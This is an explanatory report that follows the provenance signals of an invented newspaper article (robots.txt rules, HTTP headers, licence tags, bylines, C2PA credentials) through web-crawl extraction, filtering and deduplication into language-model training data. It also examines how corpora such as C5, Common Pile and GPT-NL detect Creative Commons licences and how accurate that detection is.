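# Do machine-readable provenance signals survive into what foundation models learn?

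## What are provenance signals, and what would it mean for one to survive?

A provenance signal is any machine-readable mark that records where a work comes from, who made it, when, the terms for using it, or how good it is. Web publishers have attached such marks to their sites since the 1990s, often for search engines. For example, a file might list the pages a search engine may fetch, a link might point to a licence, or a few lines of hidden code might give the author's name.

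Developers of large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) now download the same pages as training material. Some newer marks deal directly with that use, such as opt-out signals, which are machine-readable requests not to crawl a work or not to train on it. Others, such as a date or a byline, can help anyone judge how far to trust a page. There are several processing steps between the page and the trained model, and a mark can be lost at any of them.

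### Where the signals sit

Take an invented case. On 3 March 2026 a local newspaper, the Millbrook Courier, publishes an article by Dana Okafor headed "Council votes to reopen Eastgate bridge", with a photograph of the bridge at the top. The paper is happy for others to reprint the story with credit, so it uses a Creative Commons licence, one of a family of standard public licences. It would also prefer that nobody train AI on the story. (Whether that licence and that wish fit together is a question for lawyers.)

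The first place to look is a separate file, robots.txt, which sits at a fixed address on the site. A crawler, meaning a program that downloads pages in bulk, is supposed to fetch this file before anything else. Martijn Koster introduced the convention in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, standardised it in 2022. A rule takes two lines:

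```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /archive/
```

Here the Courier asks the crawler named ExampleBot not to crawl its archive, but ExampleBot can ignore the request. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues) states that such rules "are not a form of access authorization", and a site that wants to keep crawlers out needs a password or some other access control.

Those rules cover only fetching, but an IETF working group is drafting an extension that covers use. Under the August 2026 version, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), the Courier could let crawlers in and add the line `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`, which asks them not to train on what they take. A crawler goes by the robots.txt in force when it fetches a page, so if the Courier adds the line in June, a copy taken in March carries no such request.

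The same line can go in the HTTP header, a short block of technical information that a server sends before the page. Browsers process the header but don't display it to readers.

A page's HTML can also carry provenance signals. HTML is text plus markup, and the markup can hold a lot of information that browsers don't display. A licence link looks like `<a rel="license" href="...">`, where the `rel` attribute marks the link's target as the page's licence. A meta tag might read `<meta name="author" content="Dana Okafor">`. Many news sites also include a block of JSON-LD, a format for structured facts, with entries such as `"datePublished": "2026-03-03"`.

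Provenance signals also appear in the visible text, such as the line "By Dana Okafor, 3 March 2026" under the headline and a copyright line at the foot of the page. The same sentence can be both visible text and part of the code. Google's *Article (Article, NewsArticle, BlogPosting) structured data* gives two ways to mark up the same author and date, one in a hidden JSON-LD block and the other as markup wrapped around an ordinary byline. The simplest notice in Creative Commons' *CC REL by Example* is a readable sentence naming the "Creative Commons Attribution License", with a link to the licence's address. Removing the markup leaves the sentence but loses the version number, which appears only in the address.

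The last place is inside the photograph's file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, publishes a standard for what it calls content credentials. A camera or editing program writes a manifest, usually stored in the image file, that lists statements about the picture ("taken on 2 March, then cropped"). It adds a hash (a short number computed from the picture's data) and signs the whole with a cryptographic key. If anyone alters the picture or the manifest, the two no longer match. C2PA acknowledges that people can remove a manifest and that a valid signature is no evidence that the picture or the statements about it are true.

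Text has no such container, and Illyes and Thomson note that plain text, which language models mostly train on, has no standard way to embed metadata (information about a document that is not part of its main text). C2PA's workaround encodes the manifest in invisible Unicode characters, so that it is copied and pasted along with the words. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, raised the scheme with the committee that maintains Unicode, objecting that it breaks the standard's rules for those characters.

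### Two senses of "machine-readable"

All of these marks are called "machine-readable", a term that laws also use. The EU's 2019 copyright directive, for example, mentions "machine-readable means" as a way for rights holders to reserve their rights over text and data mining. The term can mean that a program can parse a statement or that a program can act on it, and the second is much harder to achieve.

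*Defining Machine Readability for Usage Preferences and Policy Expression* (Vaughan, 2026), an Internet-Draft from July 2026, gives the clearest account of the difference between parseable and actionable statements. In the draft, a statement is parseable if every program that follows the format recovers the same structure from it. It is actionable if a program can determine from it, without human help, whether its next action is allowed. Vaughan works for the Common Crawl Foundation, a non-profit that crawls the web and gives away the results, but published the draft as an individual, so it doesn't represent the views of any IETF working group.

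Suppose the Courier pastes its full terms of service into a JSON field. Any program can parse the field, but no crawler can use the pages of legal prose inside it. A rule that "use must be fair" also fails, since no program can check fairness. `train-ai=n` does better because a published specification fixes its meaning. Vaughan calls this property interpretability and contrasts it with a home-made field called `may_train`, whose meaning each reader has to guess. But `train-ai=n` is actionable only for some purposes. A developer can use it to decide whether to train on a page, but it doesn't specify whether a search engine may index that page. A licence link may lead to a standard Creative Commons licence, which has a fixed meaning, or to the publisher's own terms page, which is prose. The markup looks the same in both cases.

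Vaughan lists two further properties that people include in the term. A signal is discoverable if a crawler can find it by a general method, and verifiable if a crawler can establish that it is unaltered and comes from someone entitled to make it. Of the ten or so mechanisms in the draft's survey, only C2PA's is verifiable, and only partly, because a signature proves who signed but not that the signer had any right to speak for the work. Vaughan also warns developers against using a missing property as an excuse to ignore a signal, since an unsigned opt-out still conveys what the publisher wants.

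Vaughan rules out using language models to close the gap by reading legal prose, because a model can give different answers to the same question, can invent terms that aren't there, and costs too much to run on every page of a crawl. The cost objection is strong for a crawler that must decide within moments whether to fetch a page, but weaker for a company that could read each site's terms once, at leisure, and store the answer. The worry about inconsistent answers applies to both.

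Both senses of "machine-readable" refer to reading by a crawler or filter, not by the trained model. The training text may therefore include a vague copyright line that no crawler can act on but omit an HTTP header that one can.

### How a language model is trained

Training starts with a crawl, which collects billions of HTML pages. A program called an extractor turns each page into plain text, dropping menus, footers, hidden elements and markup. Developers then remove duplicates and pages they judge to be poor. The remaining text is the corpus, which the model trains on.

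Software cuts the text into tokens, which are short chunks, often a word or part of a word, and gives each one a number. The model's task is to predict the next token from the ones before it. Given "The council voted to reopen the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss measures how badly it did: it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "bridge" came next and the model had given it a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is about 4.6. The training program then nudges the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this across the corpus. For a document of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, the average loss is

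loss = −(1/T) · [ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

where p(a | b) is the probability that the model gives to a after b. Every x is a token of the text. The formula has no term for the author, the date or the licence, so unless those facts appear among the tokens they can't affect the sum.

This first and longest stage is called pretraining. Finetuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Post-training is the set of stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, typically using example conversations and scores for the model's own answers. These later stages change the data and how the model is scored, but the input is still a string of tokens.

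Developers often have the missing facts. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models on FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of English web pages that stores a web address and a quality score with each document. These are record fields, meaning dataset columns separate from the one that holds the text. Ordinary pretraining uses only the text column and, as Fan and colleagues observe, systematically discards source, author and date. A model can use such a field only if someone writes it into the text. Fan and colleagues placed the address between two special tokens in front of the document and left this prefix out of the loss, so that the model could use the address without having to predict it. This method, called metadata conditioning, changes each term in the formula to ln p(x_t | tag, x₁, …, x_t₋₁).

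### Surviving in the record, in the text and in what the model learns

Back to the Courier. Suppose that a crawler has fetched the article, an extractor has done its work, and the dataset now holds this row:

```
date:     2026-03-03
licence:  CC BY 4.0
text:     Council votes to reopen Eastgate bridge. By Dana Okafor. The council ...
```

The licence survives in the record. Anyone who opens the dataset can look it up, count it or filter by it, but a model trained on the text column will never receive it. The byline survives in the text, so its words are among the tokens. The photograph and its credentials are gone, and so is the request in robots.txt, because nobody made a column for it. The loss of the request is easy to miss because, as Vaughan points out, when a signal travels separately from the work, a program further down the line can't tell whether the publisher never stated a preference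 or somebody removed it. A blank column in a dataset is ambiguous in the same way. Reprints make things worse, because if another site republishes Okafor's story, as the licence allows, a crawler that finds it there will check that site's robots.txt and not the Courier's.

Showing that a mark survives in what a model learns, and not only in its training text, takes an experiment that compares two models trained on the same articles, one with the mark in the text and one without. The model trained with the marks might be able to name Okafor as the author, imitate the Courier when a prompt opens with the newspaper's name, or rely more on facts that came with a trusted source attached. It might also do none of this. One byline among trillions of tokens can easily leave no measurable trace, so finding a mark in the corpus is weak evidence that it had any effect. A model's knowledge about sources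 also doesn't have to come from marks. Local news has a recognisable style, and a model could learn to identify where Okafor's article came from by the prose alone, in which case the byline would have survived in the text without contributing to that knowledge.

A signal can also affect what a model learns without reaching the model, by determining whether a document enters the corpus. Suppose the crawler had stored the Courier's `train-ai=n` and the developer's filter had acted on it by removing the row before training. The model would not learn from Okafor's account, and it would have no information that the Courier had objected or that anything was missing. It could still learn that the bridge reopened if a rival paper covered the same vote and had not opted out.

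Quality scores can work the same way. In FineWeb-Edu, a program called a classifier, rather than the publisher, rates each page from 0 to 5 for educational value. A developer can drop every page below a cut-off or repeat the best pages several times, and either choice changes the model without putting a score in the text.

How far a signal has to survive therefore depends on its purpose. The Courier wants its article left out, so its request only has to stay in the record until the filtering step. Another developer might want to train on both Okafor's report and an anonymous forum post about the bridge, and have the model weigh them differently because of their sources. That developer has to include each text's source in the training tokens.

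## Which signals are lost between the web page and the training text?

Suppose the Courier's bridge article carries six provenance signals on the day a crawler fetches it:

```
robots.txt    Content-Usage: train-ai=n
HTTP header   Content-Usage: train-ai=n
meta tag      <meta name="license" content="CC BY 4.0">
JSON-LD       "author": "Dana Okafor", "datePublished": "2026-03-03"
byline        By Dana Okafor, 3 March 2026
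footer        © 2026 Millbrook Courier. Text licensed under CC BY 4.0.
```

The words "CC BY 4.0" in the footer link to the licence. In the usual open pipelines, the first four marks never reach the text that a model trains on. The byline and the footer might, depending largely on which extractor the corpus's developers chose.

### What Common Crawl stores

Many open corpora start from Common Crawl's archive of the web, which goes back to 2007. Common Crawl's *Get Started* describes three kinds of file. WARC files hold the raw crawl, including each page's HTTP header and the HTML as the server sent it. They contain all of the Courier's six signals except the robots.txt rule. Common Crawl publishes its copies of robots.txt in separate files, so a developer who wants to know which rule the Courier had in place on the day of the crawl has to find the site there and match the dates.

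WAT files hold metadata that Common Crawl computes from the WARC files, including the HTTP headers and the page's title, meta tags and links. The WAT file contains the Courier's header, its licence meta tag and the address behind the footer link. It doesn't contain the JSON-LD, which sits inside a script element, because the published layout of a WAT record has no entry for scripts. The byline is also missing because it is ordinary text.

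WET files hold a page's plain text, preceded by a few lines giving the page's address and the time of the crawl. The text is crudely extracted. Common Crawl's sample, Wikipedia's article on Saturn, opens with "Jump to content", "Main menu" and many other menu items. This helps preserve visible notices, because a program that leaves in the menus will also leave in the byline and the footer.

Developers of several older corpora, including C4, RedPajama and Dolma, took their text from WET files. Many later developers ran their own extractors on the WARC files instead, and two comparisons support that choice. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens of either WET text or text extracted from WARC files, and the models trained on extracted text did clearly better on standard benchmarks. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues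 (2025), in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, found the same with a one-billion-parameter model, which averaged 40.6% when trained on WET text and between 44.0% and 44.7% when trained on text from three different extractors.

Removing menus and cookie banners from a web page also removes the copyright lines that sit among them, even if nobody meant to remove those lines.

### How an extractor picks out the main text

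Three extractors produced the text of the best-known recent corpora. The chip maker NVIDIA used jusText for Nemotron-CC, Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, used Trafilatura for FineWeb, and DCLM, a project for comparing training datasets, used Resiliparse.

jusText cuts a page into blocks and sorts each into main content or boilerplate. It looks at the block's length, at how much of the block is links, and at how often stopwords occur, meaning very common words such as "the" and "of". A long block with plenty of stopwords and few links is probably prose. The Courier's footer has ten words, three of them inside a link, and barely a stopword among them, so it looks like boilerplate. The byline is not much better off. For similar reasons jusText tends to remove data tables and blocks of computer code, which are often the most useful things on their pages.

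Trafilatura uses hand-written rules about which HTML elements usually hold an article and which hold clutter, and it can fall back on jusText or a third program. One of its stated aims is to leave out headers and footers. Hugging Face ran it for FineWeb with a setting that favours precision, which makes it more likely to drop text that may not belong to the article.

Resiliparse's developers put speed first, and it relies on simple rules about tags and text patterns. It lets more clutter through. Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, measured how much, using pages that came with two lists of short phrases: some that a good extraction must contain, and some from the boilerplate that it must leave out. On 1,497 pages Resiliparse let through 22.8% of the boilerplate phrases and Trafilatura 6.6%. (It also found more of the wanted phrases, 74.5% against 69.5%.)

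If licence notices survive extraction as often as other boilerplate, the Courier's footer is more than three times as likely to survive DCLM's extractor as FineWeb's. Foley didn't count licence notices separately, so the scores can't confirm that assumption. They also don't measure how often bylines survive, because the benchmark stores the author and date separately from the main text.

### Three extractors, one set of filters

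The choice of extractor also affects which pages end up in the corpus. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran all three extractors on the same raw pages from Common Crawl. They then put each version through the same steps, copied from DCLM: rule-based filters, removal of duplicates, and a classifier that keeps the top 11% of pages by quality score. Finally, they compared which pages remained.

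Of all the pages that survived in at least one version, 61% survived in only one.

The filters were identical, but the extractors passed them different text. One extractor might return the Courier's article whole, another might lose the opening paragraphs, and a third might add forty lines of menu. These differences can determine whether a page near the cut-off is kept. Deduplication could also account for part of the 61%. If two sites carry the same story, one version of the corpus may keep the first site's copy and another version the second's, and the two copies would be counted as different pages. Li and colleagues checked for this by pooling the three versions and removing duplicates again. The pool shrank by only 7 to 8%, so chance choices between near-copies can't explain most of the difference.

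The skew also appears at the level of individual sites. Among web domains with at least 50 surviving pages, a single extractor accounted for at least 60% of those pages in about 27% of domains, and at least 80% in 7.6% of domains. A newspaper could be well represented in DCLM and nearly absent from FineWeb because of how its page template is built. If the Courier's editor searches FineWeb for the bridge story and finds nothing, that is weak evidence about any model trained on a different dataset.

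Developers who look only at benchmark scores will see little sign of this and conclude that extractors are interchangeable. On a standard suite of language tasks, models with seven billion parameters scored 42.6 when trained on the Resiliparse version, 41.9 on the Trafilatura version and 41.2 on the jusText version. At one billion parameters, where the team repeated the Resiliparse and Trafilatura runs three times, the averages were 28.3 and 28.6, a difference well within the noise.

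Extractors differ in what they delete. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues collected pages with genuine data tables, made them a fifth of the training mix, and tested the models on questions about tables. The model trained on Resiliparse's text answered 11.9% correctly. With Trafilatura, which sometimes lost the contents of cells, the score was 3.7%. With jusText, which generally removed the tables, it was 1.6%, hardly better than the 1.1% for a model trained without those pages. The team acknowledges that the extractors differ in other ways too, but the results are what one would expect if a model can't learn from an element the extractor removed. The team didn't run the same test for bylines or licence notices, but there's no obvious reason for them to be an exception.

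### What Trafilatura can report, and whether anyone asks

An extractor can keep provenance. Trafilatura's source code includes functions that look for a page's author, date and licence and return them separately from the text. To find the author, it checks many meta tags and any JSON-LD on the page, with the byline as a fallback. To find the licence, it looks first for links labelled `rel="license"`, then for footer links to Creative Commons licences.

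On the Courier's page it would therefore get Dana Okafor and 3 March 2026 from the JSON-LD. It would ignore the licence meta tag, because the code never looks for a licence there. But it would find the footer link and return "CC BY 4.0", which means that it can take the licence from the same footer that it leaves out of the text. (How often such answers are right is a separate matter.)

Trafilatura extracts this metadata only if the user turns on `with_metadata`, according to *Core functions*. Neither of two pipelines that use Trafilatura has a place to store the author or licence. Hugging Face's account of how it ran the program for FineWeb mentions the precision setting but not a request for metadata. In NVIDIA's data-preparation library, NeMo Curator, the Trafilatura step takes in HTML and returns a list of text strings, according to *nemo_curator.stages.text.download.html_extractors.trafilatura*.

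### Filters that cut lines and filters that cut pages

Text that gets past the extractor meets a set of filters, written to catch junk. Some of them catch provenance signals by accident.

C4, which Google researchers built from an April 2019 crawl, has the bluntest rules. Its developers kept only lines that end in a punctuation mark, and removed short lines and any line with a phrase such as "terms of use" or "cookie policy". These rules keep the Courier's footer, which ends with a full stop, but remove the byline, which doesn't. They would also remove the footer if it read only "© 2026 Millbrook Courier", with no full stop.

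Many copyright notices did survive into the training text. Schaul, Chen and Tiku, who analysed C4 for the Washington Post in 2023, found the copyright symbol in it more than 200 million times. Penedo and colleagues count about 172 billion tokens in C4, which works out to roughly one symbol per 860 tokens. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, because C4's text came from WET files, which included page footers. The count also doesn't show how many notices the filters removed, and a bare symbol conveys very little about what anyone may do with the page.

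Penedo and colleagues tested C4's rules for FineWeb and adopted all of them except the one about punctuation, which by itself removed around 30% of the tokens. So if Trafilatura keeps Okafor's byline, FineWeb's filters probably won't remove it. The team kept the rule that deletes lines mentioning terms of use. They didn't think it was worth testing on its own because it removes less than 0.5% of tokens, which was a sensible decision for benchmark scores. But it means FineWeb's pipeline is designed to delete sentences such as "Our terms of use do not permit AI training".

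FineWeb also has filters that reject whole pages. One drops a page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, and another if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. Okafor's byline is 28 characters long and has no full stop. One such line won't get an article rejected, but a gallery page made up mostly of picture credits could be dropped, along with the photographers' names.

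Some newer pipelines cut individual lines and keep the rest of the page. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) deletes web addresses from the running text, along with lines that are mostly capitals, contain a single word, or contain only a date or time. These rules would keep Okafor's byline, because her name and the date share a line, but would delete "BY DANA OKAFOR" or a line containing only "2026-03-03". In a sample of 10,000 Common Crawl files, they removed 73 million tokens of web addresses and 3.8 million tokens of bare dates and times. The pipeline rejects the whole page if the line-cutting step removes more than 5% of the page's words.

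FLUX's filters left 27.2 billion tokens after deduplication, 16% more than a version that relied on rejecting whole pages, and a small model trained on the result scored slightly higher. If other developers copy this approach, their corpora will contain more articles like Okafor's but fewer of the short lines that show where an article came from.

### Deduplication and the wrong address

Suppose four other sites reprint the story, as the Courier's licence allows. Training on all five copies wastes time and makes the model more likely to memorise the article, so developers look for near-duplicates and keep one copy from each set.

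FineWeb's method is MinHash. The program breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 short numbers from them, in 14 groups of eight. It treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. Any single number agrees with probability s, where s is the similarity of the two documents' sets of sequences, so the chance of a match is

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

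The *FineWeb Datasheet* works this out as 77% for documents that are 75% similar and 98.8% for documents that are 85% similar.

Two copies of an 800-word article, one with the Courier's ten-word footer and one without, are nearly 99% similar because the footer adds only ten sequences to about 800. The method is practically certain to match them, and it cannot detect that the ten extra words state the licence.

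FineWeb's program keeps one document at random from each cluster of duplicates. If all five copies of Okafor's story fall into one cluster, the chance that the Courier's own copy survives is one in five. If a reprint survives instead, the record gives the reprinter's address. Anyone who looks up the licence through that address will find the reprinter's terms, which may be "all rights reserved". If the reprinter left off Okafor's name, the record will lack it too. Publishers who let others reprint their work most freely are affected most, because each extra copy in a cluster lowers the chance that the original survives.

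The draw for which copy is kept also happens more than once. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls together, which discarded up to 90% of the oldest ones. To their surprise, this barely helped, and in the old crawl they examined, the remaining text was worse than the text they had removed, so they chose to remove duplicates within each crawl separately. As a result, FineWeb may hold the Courier's copy from one crawl and a reprinter's copy from the next, with different addresses on nearly the same text.

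Other pipelines also look for repeated paragraphs. FLUX's checks each paragraph against a compact record of the text it has already processed and drops those that are mostly repetition. This step could remove nearly all copies of a notice that a newspaper prints under every article, even where an extractor lets them through.

### What the published records keep

Each FineWeb record has nine fields: the text, an identifier, the name of the crawl, the page's URL, the date the page was crawled, the path of the source WARC file, the language, the language classifier's confidence score, and the number of tokens. For Okafor's story, the crawl date might be some day in April, or a day three years later if Common Crawl fetched the page again.

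The datasheet's example is a recipe for a peanut and jam dessert, crawled on 15 October 2021. The text credits "Tony, one of the Wedgwood chefs" with the idea of adding crushed peanuts. The record has no field for who wrote the page, when, or on what terms. The datasheet names a licence, the Open Data Commons Attribution License, but Hugging Face chose it for the dataset as a whole, and it doesn't indicate the terms of the individual pages.

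Hugging Face's *fineweb edu* page lists the same fields, plus two for the educational score. In its preview, the date column is empty, but the first text begins "No. 24; Updated March 2011", so the model will read a date that a person checking the column would not find. A newer Hugging Face corpus, made from documents with numbered pages, records more metadata, including which extractor produced each text, several quality scores, and how many duplicates the text had, but it still has no column for author or licence.

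So these corpora keep the facts their developers needed to build and filter them. A licence column, like the one in the earlier invented dataset's row for the Courier's article, would be unusual.

The lost signals can be recovered. A FineWeb record's identifier and file path point to the exact capture in Common Crawl's archive, which still has the HTTP header, the meta tag and the JSON-LD. A developer could fetch the archived HTML for every record and fill in the missing columns, though this would be slow. If deduplication kept a reprint instead of the original page, the developer would get the reprint's HTML.

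### From the record to the tokens

For training, software packs the tokens from the text column into fixed-length windows, with a special token between documents. The windows in the FineWeb and FLUX experiments held 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words.

A mark can be among the tokens and still be out of context for most of the text it describes. A long article won't fit into one window, so if Okafor had written 4,000 words on the bridge, the byline at the top would be in the first window but not in the later ones. Longer windows would keep the byline in context for more of the article. They wouldn't help with the footer, which comes too late to affect the model's predictions for the text above it.

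### What outsiders don't know about commercial models

All of this comes from pipelines whose developers published them. Penedo and colleagues describe curation methods at the leading companies as closely guarded trade secrets, and point out that even companies that release a model's parameters often say little about its data. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers. A company that runs its own crawler receives the robots.txt file and the HTTP header when it fetches a page, and could easily store both with the text. It could also switch on an extractor's metadata option. Whether any of these companies does either isn't public, and neither is their choice of extractor.

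There is some reason to think that large developers use more than one extractor. When Li and colleagues pooled the pages from all three, they got up to 71% more tokens than from Resiliparse alone (58% after removing duplicates again), with no loss in benchmark scores. The gain mattered most when data was scarce. With only a quarter of the raw pages, a one-billion-parameter model scored 30.8 when trained on Resiliparse's text and 33.5 when trained on the pooled text. That improvement would appeal to a company running short of web pages. Pooling would also bring in more pages like the Courier's and, as Li and colleagues warn, more copyrighted material that a single extractor would have missed.

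The table follows the Courier's article through a pipeline like FineWeb's, which starts from the WARC files. The WAT and WET columns are there for comparison. A dash means an earlier step already removed the signal.

| Signal | WARC | WAT | WET | Extracted text | Line and page filters | Deduplication | Record field | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt rule | in separate files | no | no | no | – | – | none | no |
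| HTTP header | yes | yes | no | no | – | – | none | no |
| Licence meta tag | yes | yes | no | no | – | – | none | no |
| JSON-LD author and date | yes | no entry for scripts | no | no | – | – | none (crawl date only) | no |
| Footer licence notice | yes | link only | yes | usually dropped | passes, if still there | depends which copy is kept | none | rarely |
| Byline | yes | no | yes | uncertain | passes, if still there | depends which copy is kept | none | sometimes |

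## Can a page's licence be recovered, and how often is it right?

When a pipeline drops a page's licence notice, the notice is still in Common Crawl's archived HTML. Several teams have gone back to that HTML to look for licences because they wanted to train on text whose owners allow reuse. Finding a licence on a page is fairly easy, but it's harder to work out how much of the page it covers and whether whoever put it there had the right to grant it.

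These teams mostly look for Creative Commons licences, which a program can recognise easily because each has a fixed web address containing an abbreviation and a version number. A link ending in `by/4.0` points to version 4.0 of the licence that requires only credit. Adding `nc` forbids commercial use, `nd` forbids adaptations, and `sa` (share-alike) requires adaptations to carry the same licence. CC0 waives all the owner's rights.

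### Searching the HTML for a pattern

The simplest method treats the page as one long string and searches it for such a link. Habernal, Zayed and Gurevych (2016), in *C4Corpus*, ran a search of this kind over Common Crawl's November 2015 crawl, which held about two billion records. They ended up with 12 million pages after removing boilerplate and duplicates. (Despite the name, C4Corpus has nothing to do with Google's C4.)

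Habernal and colleagues tested the search on 100 English pages that they labelled by hand. Of the pages it flagged as licensed, 97.97% were, and it missed no licensed pages. Those percentages correspond to 99 flagged pages, 97 of them correct, so the test included only three unlicensed pages, and the search wrongly flagged two of them. The test is therefore good evidence that the search finds licences, but almost no evidence about how it handles unlicensed pages that contain a licence link. It also checked only whether a page had some Creative Commons licence, not whether the search had picked the right one. An earlier project, which Habernal and colleagues cite, looked for Creative Commons links on German WordPress blogs and reported an accuracy of 0.65.

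The typical mistake is to misjudge what a licence covers. A blog page may show several photographs, each under its own licence, or a home page may list articles whose licences differ. Habernal and colleagues labelled such home pages "CC-Undetermined" and warned users to check every licence against the original HTML.

Nine years later, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues adapted the same pattern for *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), an eight-terabyte corpus of public domain and openly licensed text. They ran it over 52 Common Crawl snapshots and kept pages with a CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0 marker. They expected many false positives, such as pages that credit a CC BY image but have no licence for their text.

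Text searches can also miss licences. Many sites show theirs as an image badge, which a search for the text "CC BY" won't find, though a search for the licence's link will if the badge links to it. Some notices have no correct reading because they are contradictory. Kandpal and colleagues give the example "All rights reserved / CC-BY", where even a lawyer couldn't tell from the page alone which part applies.

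### Ranking licences by where they sit

Bram Vanroy built C5, the Common Crawl Creative Commons Corpus, with a program that parses each page's HTML into a tree and records where on the page it found each licence. This is much slower than a pattern search, according to the project's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *commoncrawl-creativecommons*. But a licence in a meta tag is more trustworthy than a stray link in the middle of a page, and a pattern search can't easily distinguish the two.

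When C5 finds several licences, it ranks them by type of location and takes the top one as its best guess. Meta tags rank first, then JSON-LD, then link tags (code elements that readers don't see), then ordinary hyperlinks. It breaks ties in favour of licences in the page's head, then those in the footer.

Suppose a local historian blogs about the old Eastgate bridge. The post is under a non-commercial licence, and the historian has borrowed a photograph that is under CC BY:

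```
meta tag   <meta name="license" content=".../by-nc/4.0/">
caption    Photo: <a href=".../by/2.0/">CC BY 2.0</a>
```

A search that keeps any page with a CC BY link would keep this one because of the photograph. C5 would produce a row like this:

```
potential_licenses      by-nc (meta tag), by (hyperlink)
license_abbr            by-nc
license_version         4.0
license_location        meta_tag
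license_disagreement    true
```

The guess is correct, and the last field shows that the page carried more than one type of licence. C5 ignores version numbers here, so CC BY 2.0 and CC BY 4.0 would count as agreeing. If the historian had put the non-commercial licence in a footer link instead of a meta tag, both candidates would be ordinary hyperlinks, and the footer rule would still pick the right one.

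If the historian reserves all rights but states this only in words, the photograph's licence is the only candidate. C5 would then assign CC BY to the page without flagging a disagreement. The flag catches conflicts between Creative Commons licences, but it misses the more serious error, where the only such licence on a page applies to something else. A developer can reduce this risk by discarding licences found only in ordinary hyperlinks, but this also removes many that do apply to the page.

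### What people found when they checked

The best evidence on how often a detected licence is right comes from Kandpal and colleagues, who checked their pattern's matches by hand. They examined the 1,000 web domains with the most matching content to see whether the Creative Commons licence applied to all the text on each site. They confirmed that it did for 537 domains and excluded the other 463, where the licence covered only images or part of the text, or where they couldn't confirm what it covered.

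The check tests whether a licence covers a whole site, so this figure is not an error rate for pages. A newspaper that puts half its articles under CC BY fails the check, even though the pattern would be correct for half of its pages. The sample also contains only the largest sites. On those sites, a Creative Commons link covers the whole site not much more than half the time.

The team later rechecked the 537 domains, according to the dataset's page, Common Pile's *Creative Commons Common Crawl*. They used OpenAI's o3 model to examine each domain and identify those with an open licence. Where o3 rejected a domain that a person had approved, a second team of people made the final decision. This process could only remove domains, so it couldn't restore sites that the first reviewers had rejected by mistake. It also couldn't catch errors that the reviewers and o3 both made. The number of domains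 removed is unknown because the page has "todo" in its place.

Checking a few hundred domains once avoids most of the cost Vaughan objected to, and having people settle disputed cases reduces the harm from inconsistent answers.

Kandpal and colleagues' counts for the 52 crawls add up to about 260 million documents. The raw version of the dataset has 51.1 million, and the filtered version used for training has 6.9 million, or 2.6% of the 260 million.

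The domain check accounts for only some of the 97% fall. The 260 million is a sum over crawls, so a page that stayed online for ten years may appear in it dozens of times, and the team found a lot of duplication. Filters for language, quality, length and toxicity then removed many pages whatever their licence. The counts don't separate the effect of the domain check from these other causes, so they can't be used to work out what share of the licences were wrong.

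The team would probably have excluded the Courier's article too. Its licence is clear and correct, but the team kept only pages from the 1,000 largest domains, which are unlikely to include a local newspaper.

*MixtureVitae* (2025), another corpus of permissively licensed text, starts from a list of about 50 domains for part of its web data instead of detecting licences page by page. Two of its authors, one with a legal background, read the sites' terms of use, sometimes in archived copies. This approach still needed a further check because the crawl data contained spam sites with names similar to the listed ones.

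### GPT-NL's stricter filter

C5 does not remove wrong guesses. Its first release has 147.7 million documents, including duplicates, from seven crawls and in eight languages. The developers of GPT-NL, a publicly funded Dutch language model, started from C5 and aimed for no false positives. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (April 2026), van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues describe three steps. They first kept only domains with CC BY, CC0 or public domain marks. From those domains, they kept only documents with the licence in the header or footer, where a notice usually applies to the whole site. Finally, they checked by hand every remaining domain with more than 250,000 words and dropped the smaller ones.

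The manual step was necessary because a footer can also mislead. In one of their examples, the footer says that the website's icons are under CC BY. By C5's rules, this is a licence in a good position with no competing licence, although it covers only the icons.

Only 37 million words remained, whereas C5 has about 2.8 billion tokens in Dutch alone. The total is small partly because Van Oort and colleagues excluded CC BY-SA text, and Wikipedia with it. They reasoned that a court might treat a trained model as an adaptation of its training text, in which case a share-alike licence could bind the model. Kandpal and colleagues accepted both, so developers can identify the same licence correctly and still disagree about whether it permits training.

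The filtered web pages make up about 0.1% of the Dutch text in GPT-NL's public corpus. Most of the rest came from councils, courts, ministries and archives, often by direct arrangement. For a developer who needs to be certain of the licence, asking the owners produced far more text than searching web pages for licences.

### Licences from people who don't own the text

A licence notice can also be clear but false. Kandpal and colleagues call it licence laundering when someone, usually not the owner, redistributes a copyrighted work under an incorrect licence. Suppose a blogger copies an all-rights-reserved story from the Courier's rival, and the blog's template adds a CC BY meta tag to every post. C5 would rank that tag above everything else on the page. Examining the page can't expose the error, because the evidence is on another site. If deduplication keeps the blog's copy and deletes the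 original, only the false licence remains.

The Common Pile selected whole sources rather than individual pages. Any YouTube uploader can select CC BY, so the team hand-picked over 2,000 channels that publish their own material. They removed wikis that consisted largely of song lyrics or transcripts. They also left out OpenAlex, a large index of academic papers, and YouTube-Commons, a collection of video transcripts, because they couldn't be confident that the licences came from the copyright holders.

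GPT-NL includes text from both. Its OpenAlex portion has about 48 billion English tokens, over a thousand times the size of the web text that its developers filtered severely. Van Oort and colleagues did a separate evaluation of their datasets, but a corpus is only as reliable as its least reliable large source, and the two teams reached opposite conclusions about the same source.

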